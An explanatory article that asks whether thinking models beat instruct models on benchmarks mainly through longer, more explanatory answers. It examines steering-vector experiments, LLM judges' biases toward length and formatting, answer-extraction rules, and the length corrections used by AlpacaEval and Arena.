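# Do thinking models score higher mainly because they write longer answers?

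## What is being compared, and how can a longer answer raise a score?

A thinking model, also called a reasoning model, is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it gives its final answer. On benchmarks of mathematics, logic and programming, thinking models score well above models that answer directly. They also write several times as much, in a more explanatory style. The same training produces the higher scores and the longer answers, so comparing scores alone cannot show how much of the lead comes from better reasoning and how much from length and style. Style became a serious possible explanation in 2025, when researchers closed over half of the gap between a base model and a thinking model by adding a single "bias vector" to the base model's internal activations. They described the vector as carrying a more self-contained and pedagogical style.

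### Base, instruct and thinking models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers can train it further into an instruct model, which follows instructions and answers without a separate reasoning phase, or into a thinking model. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes all three. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how each was made.

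The developers first trained Olmo 3 Base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word pieces) of text. To make Olmo 3 Think, they trained the base model on examples of long reasoning to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check of its answers determines the reward. Each Olmo 3 Think response contains reasoning text, called the trace, and a final answer. Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same kinds of training with different data. The developers adjusted some of that data to encourage concise responses, so part of the length gap between the two models is deliberate.

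The labels "base", "instruct" and "thinking" overlap. Olmo 3 Base saw instruction data and thinking traces late in its own training, to prepare it for later stages. Many current models combine the instruct and thinking roles, with a switch that turns the thinking phase on or off, but turning it off does not stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions with thinking disabled. When the researchers told five models to give only the answer, just 40% or so of the open-ended responses complied, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The usual comparison is therefore between short and long reasoning, and very little of it involves models that do no written reasoning at all.

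### How much longer the answers are

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five thinking models with five baselines, mostly instruct models, on 100 varied reasoning tasks. The thinking models were distilled, meaning their developers had trained them to imitate the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The thinking models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the baselines. They also used a larger share of those sentences to backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples, and a smaller share to bring in outside knowledge. The experiment capped responses at 1,000 tokens, which probably cut off some reasoning traces, so the true difference in length is likely more than twofold.

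A second measurement removes the differences between models by testing one model with thinking on and off. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. It wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning with thinking on, while its whole response averaged 1,664 tokens with thinking off.

They also tested the smaller Olmo 3 models on the same benchmark. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got 91.2% right with 925 tokens per response, and Olmo-3-7B-Think got 95.2% with 3,664 tokens of reasoning. Four points is a small gain for four times the text, but a score of 91% left little room for improvement. On AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, Ettinger and colleagues report 78.1% for their 32-billion-parameter thinking model and 22.9% for Gemma 3 27B, an instruct model of similar size. That gap also reflects different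 base models and training data.

### How an answer gets its score

Most reasoning benchmarks ask for a short, checkable answer, such as a number. A program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a reference answer, so nothing written before the final answer earns or loses marks. MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, at first used a parser that accepted mathematically equivalent expressions, but the parser became brittle as the problems got harder. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that they replaced it in August 2026 with a language model used only to compare the final answer with the reference. In tests on all earlier editions of the benchmark, its verdicts matched the true labels for 99.65% of responses.

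An LLM judge in the usual sense labels one response as correct or incorrect, or picks the better of two, often without a reference answer. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for instruct models, uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The score is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response.

In human preference scoring, a person acts as the judge. On the website Arena, visitors compare the responses of two anonymous models and vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. This model assigns each competitor a strength β and sets the probability that model 1 beats model 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂)). Its basic form uses only the outcomes of the votes, not the reasons for them.

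The scoring method matters a great deal here because thinking models lead mainly when answers are scored by automatic matching. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which ranks models by the votes of ordinary users, found no consistent advantage for the thinking versions of Claude models over their non-thinking versions. Thinking did help on the harder prompts, but these were rare, with reasoning tasks making up 4.0% of the prompts and coding tasks 12.4%.

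### Four routes from length to score

A longer answer may score higher simply because the judge or voter likes long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), one GPT-4 model's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked to be as concise as possible to 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Some of that rise may be deserved, since detail can be useful, but probably not all of it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge and the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it examined on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from that result.

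A judge's scores also depend on whether it is given the reasoning trace. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade a set of factual answers, 23.2% of which were right. A small judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of the answers as correct when given them alone and 88.0% when given the reasoning too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when the reasoning was included.

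A longer response may score higher because it more often ends with a complete final answer in a form that the marking program can find. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports scores for one set of responses under two extraction rules. Accuracy was 90.37% when the program took the last number in each response, and 87.87%, or 33 fewer correct items, when it took only a number that followed a prescribed marker. Losses can be much larger with weak models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the parser failed on 97.6% of one 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses to a science benchmark, but on well under 1% for most of the other models listed. Writing at length can also lower a score, because the model may hit a token limit before it reaches any answer.

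A longer answer can raise a score by giving the model more computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it processes, so a model that produces 500 tokens before answering has done more calculation than one that answers at once, even if those tokens are worthless as text. In a direct demonstration described in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), placing 50 meaningless counting tokens between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of the model Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task of adding two recalled facts. Filler placed before the question had no effect, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read. However, in the experiments in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler could not match ordinary written reasoning, and some kinds of filler badly reduced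 accuracy.

*Useful reasoning.* The extra text may contain steps that lead to the right answer, such as a full calculation or a check that catches a mistake. In the traces analysed in *ReasoningFlow* (2026), steps that the model verified and corrected were right 64% of the time before the correction and 84% after it. But some checks add little. In traces by Qwen3-32B, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer at token 797 of 3,421 on average, so more than three quarters of the trace came afterwards. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), reflection after a first answer mostly confirms it, and cutting that reflection short reduced reasoning tokens by 24.5% while lowering accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

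An explanatory style can raise a score in more than one way. A grader may prefer it, and it may produce a clear final line that a parser can read. If the model explains every step, it also has to carry out every step, so the style changes the reasoning too.

The scoring method decides which routes can operate:

| Scoring method | Grader preference | Readable answer | Extra computation | Useful reasoning |
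|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program matches the final answer | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Language model only compares the final answer with a reference | Nearly closed | Open mainly when the answer is missing or cut off | Open | Open |
| LLM judge rates the response | Open | Open when the conclusion is missing or unclear | Open | Open |
| People vote | Open | Open when the conclusion is missing or unclear | Open | Open |

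A preference for long answers therefore cannot explain a lead on a benchmark where a program checks a number, but it could still explain one where a judge or voter evaluates the whole response.

### Confounder or mediator?

Whether controlling for length makes a comparison fairer depends on the role length plays. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* defines a confounder as a variable that is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome but is not on the causal path between them. A mediator is on that path and helps explain how the cause produces its effect.

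*Regression adjustment for causal inference* gives a medical example. Physical activity reduces body weight, and obesity raises HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. A researcher who wants the total effect of activity on blood sugar but adjusts for obesity removes the part of the effect that comes through weight loss, and may understate the benefit of activity. If obesity were a confounder, the same adjustment would be correct. The researcher needs knowledge of the subject to determine which case holds, because the regression alone cannot show it.

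For thinking models, the cause of interest is reasoning ability and the outcome is the score. Under grader preference and readable answer, length is a confounder, because training made the model both better at reasoning and wordier, and the wordiness raises the score independently of the reasoning. Under useful reasoning, length is plausibly a mediator, because a model that solves more problems by checking its work has to write more to do the checks. Extra computation is harder to classify. The thinking model's lead comes from using more tokens if an instruct model would gain just as much from the same number, but it reflects an ability if only the thinking model can make use of them.

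Writers on evaluation have not agreed on what to call length's role in scores. Dubois and colleagues, who proposed a formula that adjusts win rates for length, call it both a known confounder and an "undesirable mediator". These labels conflict less than they seem to. If the cause under study is which model wrote the answer, length always lies on the path from that cause to the score, and the judgement is whether its effect is undesirable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Their example is a chain-of-thought explanation, which may make an answer both longer and better.

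A wrong adjustment can also overstate an effect. *Not always towards the null* shows that adjusting for a mediator can bias an estimate in any direction, for instance when another variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Problem difficulty is a likely example here, since hard problems tend to produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. Suppose a researcher compares only responses of about 1,500 tokens. The thinking model's responses will mostly be to easy problems, and the instruct model's mostly to hard ones. The comparison would therefore favour the thinking model while appearing to hold length constant.

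### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, an instruct model scores 50 on a test of 100 mathematics problems and a thinking model scores 70. Each route alone could produce the whole 20-point gap.

The grader may prefer longer answers. Suppose both models solve 50 problems, but an LLM judge with no answer key also passes 20 of the thinking model's wrong answers because their explanations are long and fluent. Marking the final answers against a key would lower the thinking model's score from 70 to 50. The researcher could also test the judge directly by lengthening the instruct model's answers without adding content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs of answers that differ in this way, along with pairs in which the longer answer is more complete, to check whether a judge is responding to length or quality.

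Alternatively, both models might solve 70 problems, but the extraction program misses 20 of the instruct model's correct answers because of their format. The control is to regrade the same responses by hand or with a more tolerant program, which would raise the instruct model's score from 50 to 70.

If extra computation explains the higher score, the wording of the trace doesn't matter. The thinking model would still score 70 if the researcher replaced its trace with meaningless filler of equal length, and the instruct model would also rise to 70 if given the same filler.

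In the last case, the thinking model first writes a wrong answer on 20 problems, then rechecks it and finds the error. Stopping each trace at its first candidate answer lowers the score to 50, and replacing the checks with filler does not restore the score.

If the researcher skips these controls and only forces the thinking model to write no more than the instruct model, the gap could vanish in all four cases. The length limit would correct a measurement error in the case of the biased judge, but in the case of the rechecked results it would remove the work that had made the answers right.

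## How much of the gap does a change of style alone close?

The figure of "over half" comes from a single experimental condition in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026), a paper that exists in two versions with very different results. In the October 2025 version, the bias vector alone raised a base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 63.4% to 76.8%, while the thinking model scored 86.4%. In the 2026 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Venhoff and colleagues train the vectors differently, drop the bias vector and close far less of the gap between the same two models. In both versions, they were testing whether thinking models learn new reasoning steps or mostly learn when to use steps that their base models can already perform, and they did not set out to measure style.

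### How the 2025 experiment worked

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Steering changes the activation h at a chosen layer to h + αv, where the steering vector v is a list of the same length and the coefficient α sets its strength. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so Venhoff and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that the base model already had the ability.

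The researchers first needed a list of the kinds of step that thinking models take. They split reasoning traces into sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each average from a few components out of a fixed set. They kept the set much smaller than usual, at 5 to 50 components, and let only three contribute to any one sentence, so that each component would capture a broad type of step rather than a detail of wording. A second language model then read sample sentences for each component and named it. The categories for QwQ-32B, as printed in 2026, include arithmetic steps, the recall of standard equations, and "meta-cognitive check-ins", brief remarks such as "Let me think."

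The 2025 hybrid used 15 categories, with one steering vector for each, plus the bias vector. Nasvytis (2025) rebuilt the system for the smallest pair of models and describes the training in *Reproducibility Report*. Each training example pairs the beginning of a thinking model's trace with the text the model wrote next. Training freezes the base model's weights and adjusts only the vector to make that continuation more probable. Each category vector learns from continuations in its own category, while the bias vector learns from continuations picked at random. The bias vector therefore captures whatever makes thinking-model text in general more probable, and nothing in the procedure restricts it to style.

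The hybrid runs both models side by side, with the base model writing the text. At each token, the autoencoder finds the most active category in the thinking model's activation, and the system adds that category's vector and the bias vector to the base model's activation. It tries several steering strengths and steers different lengths of the preceding text, which produces a set of candidate tokens. It then keeps the one with the highest probability under the thinking model. Venhoff and colleagues gave the unsteered base model the same chain-of-thought prompt (one that asks for step-by-step reasoning), so the prompt cannot explain the hybrid's gains.

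### Where the 23 points went

The largest recovery on MATH500 came from using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the thinking model. The hybrid closed 21 of the 23 percentage points between them while steering about 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues then tested three reduced versions of the hybrid on the same pair. The first used only the bias vector, the second kept the bias vector but chose the category at random, and the third kept the bias vector but replaced the trained category vectors with random directions.

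| Condition | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gain over base | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-32B) | 63.4% | – | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 13.4 | 58% |
| Bias vector plus random directions | 77.2% | 13.8 | 60% |
| Bias vector plus randomly chosen category | 77.8% | 14.4 | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 21.0 | 91% |
| Thinking model (QwQ-32B) | 86.4% | 23.0 | 100% |

The last column divides each gain by the full gap. The bias vector closes (76.8 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4) = 13.4 / 23.0, or about 58% of the gap. Adding the right category vectors at the right moments closes another 7.6 points, or 33%, which leaves 2 points, or about 9%, unrecovered.

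With 500 problems, these scores are fairly imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.9 points at 76.8%. The three reduced versions differ by at most one point, or five problems, which is too little to rank them. The hybrid's 2-point deficit against QwQ-32B could also be due to chance. Its 7.6-point advantage over the bias vector alone is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real.

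The 58% is uncertain because it is a ratio of differences between three noisy scores. Treating those scores as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. The true interval is probably narrower, since all the conditions used the same problems, but sampling error alone could put the share below half. Scores also varied between runs for other reasons. The 2025 results list two MATH500 scores for the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B, 63.4% in the comparison with QwQ-32B and 59.4% in a comparison with a distilled model. Using the lower score as the baseline would raise the bias vector's share to 64%.

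The shares in the table also can't simply be read as a division of credit, because they may depend on the order in which the vectors were added, with the bias vector first and the category vectors second. If both kinds can supply some of the same improvement, whichever comes first gets the credit for it. None of the three reduced versions used the category vectors without the bias vector, so the experiment can't show how much they would have recovered alone.

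### "Only partially"

In an appendix, Venhoff and colleagues say the bias vector makes explanations more self-contained and pedagogical, and conclude that a verbose style explains the thinking model's lead "only partially". That is correct for this pair of models, but it is a strange way to describe a vector that closed 58% of the gap on its own. The paper's main argument in 2025 was that thinking models learn when to use existing reasoning steps. The evidence for timing is that the full hybrid beat the version with randomly chosen categories by 6.6 points. The bias vector, which contains no information about which step to take next, added 13.4 points, about twice as much.

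The result may also be specific to this pair. Venhoff and colleagues ran the bias-only condition on one pair and one benchmark, and they chose that pair because the full hybrid did best there. Their other results suggest that the effect does not generalise well. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and a distilled version of it as the thinking model, the base scored 27.8% on MATH500 and the thinking model 79.8%. The full hybrid, which includes a bias vector, scored 29.6%, closing 3.5% of the 52-point gap. Unless the category vectors cancelled a large benefit, the bias vector did almost nothing for this model. This is evidence against the view that style explains most of the lead in general. It isn't decisive, because a weaker model may fail to adopt the style when steered, and the paper doesn't measure how far the style of its answers changed.

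### Is the bias vector a vector of style?

The more serious difficulty is that the bias vector may carry much more than style. A vector trained to make a thinking model's text more probable will pick up anything that is common in that text. Thinking models explain their steps at length, but they also break problems into parts, and the same team found in an earlier comparison that they backtrack and test examples more than ordinary models do. If these habits turn up in enough of the randomly chosen passages, the bias vector will make them more likely as well. So although the steered answers read as "self-contained and pedagogical", that style may not be the reason more of them are correct.

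A single constant vector may carry a lot of reasoning, so its simplicity is weak evidence that it changes mostly style. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues froze a base model and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. In an eight-billion-parameter model, this adds roughly 130,000 parameters, or about 0.0016%. The training rewarded the models for solving problems, not for imitating a thinking model's prose. The steered models matched the accuracy of fully trained reasoning models on mathematical tasks.

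An earlier draft of the paper, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), reports experiments on four base models with the benchmarks GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 is drawn. The vectors consistently made tokens associated with structured languages and logical connectors more likely. These tokens could count as style or as reasoning, so listing them doesn't resolve the same ambiguity about the bias vector. For example, a model that writes "therefore" more often may only sound more careful, but it also has to state a consequence after the word.

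A slightly richer intervention seems to recover more. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weight matrices. In the rank-1 case, each addition is the product of two vectors, ΔW = baᵀ. For an input x, the adapter adds the direction b, scaled by how closely x matches the pattern a. Its effect can therefore be strong at one token and almost absent at the next, whereas the bias vector pushes in the same direction whatever the model is writing. Venhoff and colleagues cite the work as recovering 73–90% of reasoning performance, well above 58%. The adapter's ability to respond to context is a plausible reason, but the two experiments are too different to compare number for number, and neither separates style from reasoning.

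A related experiment suggests that some reasoning habits are hard to produce with a steering vector. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it made the thinking model built from that base backtrack, but did not have this effect on the base model itself. So a direction associated with a habit can exist in the base model without being sufficient to trigger the habit there. This makes it somewhat less likely that the bias vector taught Qwen2.5-32B to backtrack, and more likely that its benefit came from something simpler, such as writing out each step. But Venhoff and colleagues obtained their vector differently, by optimising it specifically to change what the base model writes.

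### Help from the thinking model, format and length

Some of the 13.4 points may not come from the bias vector. In the 2025 hybrid, QwQ-32B indicated a category, and the system also used QwQ-32B's probabilities to select among candidate tokens. The bias-only condition is described as removing the category vectors, with no mention of a change to this selection. If the selection stayed in place, a stronger model was repeatedly choosing the base model's next token from a short list.

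The full hybrid's answers averaged 920 tokens on MATH500. If about 12% of those were steered, QwQ-32B influenced roughly 110 tokens per problem, and a few of them could easily determine whether a calculation is correct. The 15 vectors hold too little information to dictate correct answers to hundreds of different problems, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, but the selection step adds information from the thinking model at every steered token. To measure how much the selection step contributes, an experiment would have to keep it and remove every trained vector, including the bias vector. The random-direction condition comes close, but it left the bias vector on.

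A change in answer format could also account for part of the gain. A base model is not trained to present a final answer, and a vector that makes its text resemble a finished explanation may also make it state the answer clearly. The 2025 version does not specify how it graded answers. According to Nasvytis, the released code uses GPT-4.1 by default to compare the full response with the reference solution, but can instead use a program that extracts a number.

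To save money, Nasvytis used the program on 500 GSM8K problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base model. The base model scored 66.4% under the original extraction rule and 78.4% when a more tolerant rule was applied to the same responses. The hybrid gained 7.6 points from the change and the thinking model 6.8. Nasvytis inspected ten of the hybrid's responses by hand and found correct answers that the original rule had rejected because words followed the number. The base model's 12-point gain from the change of rule was nearly as large as Qwen2.5-32B's gain from the bias vector. If GPT-4.1 graded the MATH500 responses, the effect there was probably much smaller, because a judge with the reference solution can recognize a correct answer in an unusual format.

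This replication has limited value for the question of style. The reported accuracies for this pair were 83.8% for the base model and 80.8% for both the hybrid and the thinking model, so the thinking model had no lead to explain. Even with the tolerant rule, Nasvytis got 78.4% for the base model, 59.4% for the hybrid and 70.2% for the thinking model, and he did not test the bias vector by itself. He suspects that the difference in grading caused his lower scores, and allows that undetected bugs may have contributed. His attempt does not independently confirm the 58% figure.

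The 2025 version gives the average answer length only for the full hybrid, not for the base model or the bias-only answers, so we can't tell how much extra text, if any, came with the extra accuracy. The hybrid's average of 920 tokens does suggest that very long answers weren't necessary. The newer Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 8,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on the same benchmark. The hybrid nearly matched QwQ-32B's reported score with answers closer in length to an ordinary instruct model's. If the bias vector worked through style, it was probably the style of a worked textbook solution rather than of a long private deliberation.

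### The 2026 version

For the ICML version, Venhoff and colleagues rebuilt the hybrid so that it compares the two models' top-ranked next tokens. If they match, the hybrid writes that token. Otherwise, it reads the category from the thinking model's activation and adds the matching vector to the base model's activation. A small network, trained together with the vectors, sets the vector's strength based on the base model's current activation. The thinking model still determines when to intervene and with which category, but it no longer chooses the next token from a list of candidates.

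They tested nine pairs on GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 other problems from MATH. Four of the thinking models were from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained by reinforcement learning, and four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth was QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement-learning models and about 11% for the distilled ones. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

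In one example from the Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B pair, the task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. The unsteered base model answered incorrectly. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, rechecked the constraints and tried a = 8, b = −8, c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. The correct answer came from this second attempt, and presenting the first one more pedagogically would not have produced it.

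QwQ-32B and its base model supplied the strongest evidence in 2025, and the only evidence on the bias vector, but later became one of the weaker cases. The share of the gap recovered on MATH500 fell from 91% to 14.3%. An earlier ICML abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted five reinforcement-learning models and four distilled ones. The final paper puts QwQ-32B in its own category and reports an average recovery of about 20%, close to that of the larger distilled models.

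Part of this fall comes from the thinking model's own score, which rose from 86.4% to 98.3%. Nobody steers the thinking model, so the new vectors can't have caused that rise, and the causes must lie in how the researchers ran or graded the model. In 2026 they scored the answers with an LLM judge and checked it against human grading, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.88 out of 1. In the 2025 version they named neither the grader nor the token limit, so the exact cause is unknown. A reasonable guess is that the token limit cut off long traces, because QwQ-32B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models all scored between 85.7% and 86.4% in 2025, which looks more like a shared ceiling than equal ability.

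If QwQ-32B should have scored 98.3% in 2025, the true gap was 34.9 points, not 23. The bias vector's 13.4 points would then have closed 38% of the gap rather than 58%, and the full hybrid's 21 points would have closed 60%. The correction is rough, because better grading or a more generous token limit might have raised the base and steered scores too. Still, the base model and the hybrid wrote much shorter answers than a thinking model typically does, so a token limit would have lowered their scores less. On this calculation, a change of style closed less than half the gap, even if the bias vector consists entirely of style.

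The higher ceiling takes the hybrid's recovery from 91% to 60%, and something else has to account for the drop from 60% to 14.3%. Several things changed at once:

- The thinking model stopped selecting among candidate tokens.
- The training method for the category vectors changed.
- The recipe no longer included a separate bias vector.
- The base model received a bare question-and-answer prompt, chosen so that the prompt would not itself encourage reasoning.

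Any of these could have lowered the figure. The 2025 ablation is consistent with the loss of the bias vector explaining much of the drop, since that vector had supplied nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain. But the distilled models also recovered less. In 2025 the two larger ones recovered 57–58% of their gaps on MATH500, compared with an average of 15–20% across the three benchmarks in 2026. The loss of the thinking model's word-by-word selection would explain a broad decline just as well.

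The 76% for the reinforcement-learning models probably still includes some effect of style. Without a bias vector to capture what all thinking-model text has in common, each category vector can learn those shared features along with its own. The thinking models' prompts also included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, while the base models and hybrids received only the question. Some of the gap may therefore come from the instruction, and some of the recovery may come from vectors that reproduce its effect.

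The categories the hybrids used also suggest this in at least one case. For the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, with half a billion parameters, 32% of the steered positions on GSM8K were in the category "answer declarations", which covers phrases like "The answer is" and boxed results. Such steering may improve a score by making the model state a final answer that it has already worked out. For the two largest models in the family, this category was not among the three most frequent, and the hybrids mostly steered towards calculations, stepwise analysis and breaking a problem into parts.

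The distilled 14-billion-parameter model accidentally provides something closer to a test of style alone. On MATH500, 82% of its steered positions belonged to "problem restatement" and 17% to "metacognitive markers", so the hybrid was pushing the base model almost exclusively to restate the question and comment on its own thinking. These are among the most recognisable mannerisms of thinking models, yet the hybrid recovered only around 15–20% of the gap on average. A strong style explanation would not have predicted this result, but it is limited evidence. Restating a problem can be useful in itself, and the vectors for distilled models worked poorly in general, so they may not have induced even the mannerisms well.

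The 2026 version also adds four negative controls, conditions in which the hybrid should fail if the paper's explanation is correct. None of them changes only the style, and neither does any condition in the appendices, which cover the autoencoders, the human checks on the LLM judges, the training of the vectors and the frequency of each category. The final paper no longer includes the bias vector, so it has no counterpart to the 2025 result that raised the question of style.

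A proper test would train a vector on pairs of texts with the same reasoning, one in the base model's usual style and one rewritten in the thinking model's, so that neither text had extra checks or discarded attempts. Experiments that pad or reword reasoning while keeping its content fixed come closer to this than either version of the steering experiment. The bias vector's figures, 58% on the original scores and 38% on the later ceiling, are neither upper nor lower bounds on the effect of style. They may include the effects of reasoning habits and help from QwQ-32B, and they leave out any part of the style that a single vector cannot reproduce.

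## Do graders reward length and style instead of correctness?

The steering experiments used mathematics problems with known answers. Many other benchmarks have no answer key, so an LLM judge or a human voter decides which response is better. A change of style can raise a score on these benchmarks without correcting any mistakes. Human voters and many LLM judges favour longer or more heavily formatted answers. But this helps any wordy model, whether or not it is a thinking model, and it hasn't given thinking models a consistent lead in human votes.

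### What judges prefer when the content is the same

*Judging the Judges* measures these preferences with pairs of answers that should tie. In 50 pairs, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, both answers have the same content, but one uses Markdown headings, bold type, and lists, while the other is plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picks the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge picks the longer or formatted answer every time.

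| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges also responded to content. On 25 further pairs in which the shorter answer was cut off, all five picked the complete one 88–100% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models seem to favor extra words as well as complete answers.

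With only 50 pairs, the smaller scores are uncertain. If a judge rarely declares a tie, the standard error is about 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance. An expanded answer also may not deserve a tie, since some readers would find the longer explanation clearer. The Markdown result is better supported. On 30 of the Markdown pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

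These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The bias also varies with the test, and a judge that can read the reasoning trace may become more lenient or stricter. If the judge sees only the final response, the length of the trace can't directly affect its score, so any bias toward length or style applies only to the final response.

When judges favor length or style, their scores can be a poor guide to a model's other qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

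### Removing length from a win rate

AlpacaEval was an early case in which developers could raise a score by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues responded by asking what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term each for the model, the length and the instruction:

P(m beats b) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

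Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and θₘ − θ_b is m's general advantage over b. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, with standard deviation sd(ΔL), and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to the length difference. The tanh function flattens the effect, so doubling an already large difference adds little. The last term adjusts for unusually hard or easy instructions, where γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x.

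The length-controlled win rate comes from the same fitted equation with the length term set to zero:

Adjusted win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is slightly worse than the baseline (θₘ − θ_b = −0.2) and that the judge favors longer answers (φ = 1). On a typical instruction, where the last term is zero, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the model's predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model appears better than the baseline only because its answer is longer.

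The correction worked well on the GPT-4 model that served as the baseline. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised its ordinary win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%, but raised its adjusted rate only to 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the same request raised the ordinary rate from 15.7% to 24.4% and the adjusted rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, so more than half of the gain remained after adjustment. The extra detail may have made Claude's answers better, or the regression may have missed part of the judge's bias, and the win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

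The leaderboard changed considerably. An older GPT-4 model, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model with longer answers than the baseline fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

Dubois and colleagues report that the adjustment raised the scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the human voting site now called Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98. They offer this as evidence that the adjusted scores were better. The improvement suggests that length influenced the GPT-4 judge more than it influenced human voters. But Arena had not yet introduced its own correction for style, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the adjusted scores were free of a preference the voters shared.

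### Style control in human votes

Arena's correction followed in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the article in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it, adds style variables to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ]

As before, the β values are the models' strengths. Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, number of headings, number of bold elements or number of lists. Each γ measures how much that feature influences voters. The regression estimates the β and γ values together, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

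For each feature, z starts from (A − B)/(A + B), so the same difference counts for more between short answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the result.

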